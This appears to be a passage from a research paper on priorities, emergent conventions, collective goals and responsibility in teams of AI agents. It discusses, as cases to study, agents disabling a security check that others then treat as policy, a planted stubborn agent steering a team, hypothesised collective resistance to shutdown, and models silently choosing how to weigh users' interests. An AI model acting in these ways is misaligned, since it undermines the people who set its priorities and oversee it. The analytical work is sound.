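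The first test is about goals, and the second is about integration, meaning how closely the members' behaviour fits together. The first is nearer to what List and Pettit mean by agency, though it can't settle their dispute with Moen, who could accept that a model with one agent predicts well and still call the agent a useful fiction. The first is also harder to run, because someone has to intervene in the group or know what would happen if they did, while the second needs only a record of what the members did. But the researcher still has to choose which feature of the group to predict, and by choosing the distance from the target, Riedl already assumes that hitting the target is what matters.

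Neither test measures attention directly. The first can reveal something about priorities, since a country's A, B and D describe how it weighs its own benefit against the harm from total pollution, but not what it considered before it decided. The second counts bits regardless of what they are about, so a team that coordinated closely on one problem and ignored another could get a high score.

A test of attention would have to give a group at least two matters to deal with and check whether more work on one makes it less responsive to the other. A researcher could plant a security hole in the program from the opening example and vary how many other faults the AI team had to fix. If the team missed the hole more often when it was busier, but caught it when the orchestrator made security the priority, that would be evidence that the team has attention and can redirect it.

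## Shared priorities in teams of AI agents

The programmer in the opening example could have told the orchestrator that the program must get faster but security comes first. Whether the team acts on this depends partly on where the priority ends up. The orchestrator might write it into a task list or notes that all the agents read. The priority might also influence how the agents vote or argue. Agents can also fall into unplanned habits that may override it.

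### Task lists and shared notes

An orchestrator's task list reflects the user's interests as the orchestrator understood them. Suppose the orchestrator gives each of its eight agents one part of the program to speed up. Security is a feature of the whole program, so it may not appear in any of the eight tasks. Each agent can then do its own task well while the team ignores what the programmer cared about most. Copying "security comes first" into every task would help, but it wouldn't prevent a vulnerability that arises only when two agents' changes combine. An advantage of a list is that the programmer can read it and see what is missing.

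Many designers also give their agents roles. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) lists common ones, including critics, judges, summarizers and, for software, programmers and testers. Tillmann cites a study in which removing the role descriptions from agents' instructions caused the largest drop in performance. A role can preserve a priority that the task list omits. For example, an agent whose job is to find security holes will look for them even if no task mentions them.

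In some teams, every agent reads from and writes to a shared pool of messages. Each message reflects the priorities of the agent that wrote it, and agents can often change the pool without anyone's approval. If one agent switches off a slow security check during a test and writes "check off for now", another agent may read the message an hour later, mistake it for team policy and build on it. Agents can also overlook old messages as new ones accumulate, and the user's instructions are usually among the oldest. In one case, AI agents that left notes for one another on a public website mostly went to pages with recent entries. A designer could reduce this risk by pinning the user's instructions to the top of the pool, where no agent can edit them.

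### Votes and debate

When agents disagree, most systems decide by majority vote, by letting one agent judge, or by continuing until nobody objects. According to Tillmann, nearly all also stop after a fixed number of rounds. Tillmann infers from Arrow's theorem that there can be no best method. That inference seems hasty for the systems Tillmann reviews, which mostly answer test questions with correct answers, so one method can be better than another if it is right more often. The inference is more reasonable when the agents have to decide what matters most.

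A vote reflects the user's interests only to the extent that each voter has taken them into account, and it also reflects any biases the voters share. If eight copies of one model all underrate security, their unanimous vote is little more informative than one copy's opinion. The result can also depend on which agents talk to each other. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that discussed political issues and chose their own contacts formed like-minded clusters. When the researchers imposed a random or fixed network instead, one camp's opinions came to dominate. A designer who chooses a network only for efficiency may therefore influence the team's conclusions without intending to.

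*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines whether debate among AI agents can bring their different priorities together. It draws on 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had discussed, such as climate policy and health care. In 660 runs, the agents only filled in the same survey twice, which shows how much their answers vary without discussion. In the other 1,320, they discussed the topic for two rounds between the surveys.

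The survey asked each agent to rate a list of considerations and to rank a few policies. Flechtner used an index from political science that measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. For each pair of members, one calculates how closely their ratings of the considerations agree (as a correlation) and how closely their policy rankings agree. The index is

1 − 2 × (the average gap between these two figures).

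If every pair agreed at 0.8 on considerations but only 0.5 on policies, the gap would be 0.3 and the index 0.4. Two people who disagree sharply about both can still score well, because they disagree about policies about as much as they disagree about considerations.

| | AI groups | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the index | about 0.03 | about 0.10 |
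| Diversity of views beforehand | about 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

The agents were about as respectful as people and justified their views about as well, but discussion did much less to connect their reasons with their conclusions than it does for people. The gain of 0.03 came from groups whose instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with groups that had no discussion runs from −0.004 to 0.076, so the true effect could be zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss health care reform and on a policy about begging in Uppsala.

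The design partly explains the low starting diversity. Most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions, set to give its most likely answer each time. But groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about 9.5, half the human figure. The human assemblies were also much larger, averaging 34 people in the survey data, so the gains aren't strictly comparable.

In a pilot of 60 deliberations, Flechtner gave each agent a set of values derived from real participants' answers. This raised the starting diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index didn't improve. The agents' agreement increased on considerations but not on policies, whereas people had converged more on policies. Flechtner infers that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their conclusions. A simpler explanation is that they politely granted one another's points and kept their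 rankings. Either way, a discussion among AI agents can seem to bring different interests together while barely changing each agent's priorities.

### Who chooses the rule

An AI model may also have to combine the priorities of several people. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested what models do when two reasonable rules for combining them give different answers. In one case, two users rated five options from 0 to 10.

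| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, but the first user would hate it. Option D is best under the rule that the less satisfied user should be as satisfied as possible. When the users let the models choose the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

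Du gave the three models 1,200 conflicts like this one, half with invented ratings and half with real people's film ratings. When the request didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models simply recommended an option 93% to 98% of the time. When told to leave that choice to the users and consult them first, the models recommended an option only once in 3,600 responses. They almost always explained which option each rule would favour and asked the users which rule they wanted. When told to choose the rule themselves, the models always did.

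The models could follow either rule without error when Du named it, but their choices differed when Du named neither. The next table shows how often they then recommended the option with the highest total. Nearly all their other recommendations were for the option that was best for the less satisfied user.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented ratings, nobody named to choose | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
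| Invented ratings, model told to choose | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, nobody named to choose | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, model told to choose | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

The models were not fully consistent in these choices. When Du repeated an identical request, the recommendation changed in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. So the choice between a user who cares intensely and one who would be miserable can depend on which model they ask and which attempt they get. An orchestrator that takes instructions from both a programmer and a security officer would face the same choice, and unless someone told it to ask, it would probably choose without saying so.

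In the audit, single models also followed an explicit instruction almost perfectly. A team might do worse, since its orchestrator has to pass the instruction on. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that a fair comparison needs equal resources, and they propose dividing a team's performance by the best performance that one agent can achieve with the same amount of computing. A ratio above 1 means that the gain came from working together rather than from extra computing. They propose the ratio for task performance, but researchers could also apply it to obedience. If one agent followed the user's instruction in 96 runs out of 100 and a team in 84, the ratio would be 0.875. A team could score above 1 on speed and below 1 on respecting the user's priority, so researchers would have to measure the two separately.

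### Conventions nobody planned

Priorities can also arise from how agents adapt to one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the results of its last five rounds, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole population.

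Even so, all the agents came to use the same letter. This happened with each of the four models in the study and in populations of up to 200. But populations settled on some letters much more often than others, partly because some models were already biased toward certain letters. Given the whole alphabet, for instance, agents overwhelmingly began with A, and the population settled on it.

A simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, ruled out that explanation. Ashery and colleagues asked each model for a first choice thousands of times and found no significant preference for either letter. Yet the populations favoured one letter over the other. To find out why, they recorded how Llama 3.1, one of the models, chose after different short histories.

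The model's first choice was M 50.8% of the time. In the second round, it almost always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, which left M at 48.7%. The bias appeared in the third round, when M rose to 56.3%. Much of it came from agents that had failed to match twice. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those with the opposite history went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. These two figures would have been the same if the model had treated the letters alike. Once M was slightly more common, it produced more matches, which made it more common still.

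The members lack the group's bias only in their first choices, though the bias is sometimes described as one that the group has and its members lack. The third-round bias comes from how each agent responds to its own history, and the researchers could measure it in a single agent. Someone who knew these responses and the rules of the game could predict which letter the group would favour. Still, a safety test that gives each agent a blank memory would miss the bias. A later study of debates among AI agents, *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, stresses that a population can even settle on words that its members would be unlikely to pick on their own.

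Critics have argued that one can't distinguish such results from models repeating what they learned about these games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) disputes this. Familiarity with the game might explain why the agents repeat a success and switch after a failure, but it seems less likely to explain a preference for M over Q that appears only in the third round.

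Ashery and colleagues also tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. They began with a population that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The share of stubborn agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already in place. The low end is a single agent in a population of 48. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents that began with the less favoured letter switched without any stubborn agents.

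A convention of this kind doesn't reflect any particular party's interests. The choice between Q and M is harmless, but a programming team could drift in the same way towards calling a task finished once the program runs, because agents that accept one another's work quickly have fewer disputes. The programmer never asked for that, and no agent would have written it down as a goal. Someone could also try to change what the team does by planting one stubborn agent in it.

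### Goals that no member has

The naming game shows that a population can have a tendency that nobody gave it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) worry about a stronger possibility, that a group of AI agents could have a *goal* that none of its members has. They apply Dennett's intentional stance to groups. Saying that a termite colony aims to build a mound predicts its behaviour very well, even though it may be unreasonable to say the same of a single termite.

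Their example is a set of moderation programs on a social network. Each program only tries to increase engagement or filter out posts that users dislike, but together the programs gradually shift users' political views. They also suggest that agents which come to rely on one another might resist having any of them switched off, although no single agent tries to preserve itself.

These cases are hypothetical. Hammond and colleagues call the discussion speculative and say they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. They cite a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without a central plan. They also mention the actor-critic program, in which a short-sighted actor and a passive critic together can plan for the long term. Both examples show that simple parts can do together what none of them can do alone, but not how likely a dangerous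 collective goal is.

In the moderation example, the programs' effect on politics may be a side effect rather than a goal, just as a factory can pollute a river without aiming to. One test would be to block one of the ways the programs influence users. If the group then found another way to push opinion in the same direction, that would be evidence of a goal. The populations that returned to their favoured letter pass a weak version of this test, but that doesn't show they have a goal, since a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl passes it too.

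In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider whether large collectives of AI agents could become more capable than large human organizations. If AI agents work more efficiently when they specialize, they will have to coordinate, and the report says that "group-agency may easily emerge" from this. It describes coordination through a market, where prices direct the agents' work, or through a central agent that plans for all of them. The central agent might manage far more agents than a human boss can manage people, because it could communicate with each one directly.

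Showing that a group of AI agents is coordinated is not enough to show that the group is itself an agent. Prices coordinate steel buyers, yet hardly anyone thinks the steel market is an agent. A centrally planned collective is a better candidate, but if one agent makes all the plans, it may be simpler to say that this agent has goals and the others carry them out. The two designs would also serve different interests, because a market would tend to serve whoever gave their agents the most to spend, while a planned collective would serve whoever instructs the planner.

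Genewein and colleagues also point out that specialization in today's AI teams is often superficial. Their members are typically general-purpose models with different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel. If so, the pressure that is supposed to produce group agency may still be weak.

### Who answers for what a team does

If a team drops the programmer's priority and the faulty program exposes thousands of people's medical records, someone should presumably answer for it. To address such cases, List compares AI systems with organizations. He thinks both can be agents distinct from any human being, and that a group agent is in effect an AI system that runs on social rather than electronic hardware.

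List's comparison between organizations and AI systems matters because he sees a gap in responsibility when only individuals are blamed for what an organization did. In 1987, for example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people died. An inquiry blamed carelessness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. List argues that AI systems can leave similar gaps, since a system may do something terrible even if everyone who designed, approved and operated it was careful.

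List would fill such gaps by holding the organization or the AI system itself responsible, if it is fit to be held responsible. To be fit, it must be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgments, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and control what it does. An AI team in which one agent reported a security hole and the orchestrator left it out might well meet the information condition. The moral judgment condition is harder to meet, and List doesn't claim that existing systems meet it. He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or some person or company has agreed to take responsibility. A system's owners or operators might have to pay for any harm even when neither the system nor its makers are clearly at fault.

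*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that this last arrangement is unfair. The gap exists only because nobody was fully to blame, so filling it means holding someone liable for more than they did. In a company, some of the people who make it up have accepted roles that make them natural candidates for this liability, but an AI system isn't made up of people. The reply suggests insurance that compensates victims without blaming anyone, at least for medical AI. However, this would give developers little reason to build safer systems unless their premiums rose with the harm they caused.

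List concedes in a footnote that people constitute a group agent but only cause an AI system to exist. He thinks this makes an AI system's agency, if anything, easier to separate from human agency. A team of AI agents complicates the point because it is made up of members, as a company is, but they aren't people. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) object to modelling the responsibility of AI on that of corporations because human agents make up a corporation. Their objection seems especially strong here. After the ferry sank, investigators could at least ask which managers had been careless, whereas inside an AI team they would find only more AI agents, whose fitness for responsibility is just as doubtful.

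Mäkelä and Hakli (2016) argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that even a robot with all the abilities moral agency usually requires might not be responsible, because engineers gave it its character and this undermines its autonomy. A defender of List could answer that founders also design companies, though a company's members can later rewrite its purposes for their own reasons.

It may be possible to settle the legal question before the philosophical one. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, points out that a corporation can own property, sign contracts and be sued, although philosophers still dispute whether it is a moral agent. An AI system could in principle have similar legal standing. But a court can make a company pay because the company has money, so an AI team would need its own assets or insurance for a lawsuit against it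 to achieve anything.

Whoever pays, investigators would need to know what happened. List mentions a proposal to equip AI systems with a flight recorder like an aircraft's, which would store what a system sensed and its internal states. For a team, the recorder would also have to keep the agents' messages and every change to the task list and shared notes. From one agent's log alone, investigators might learn that it did its task correctly but not that the orchestrator had already dropped the instruction about security.
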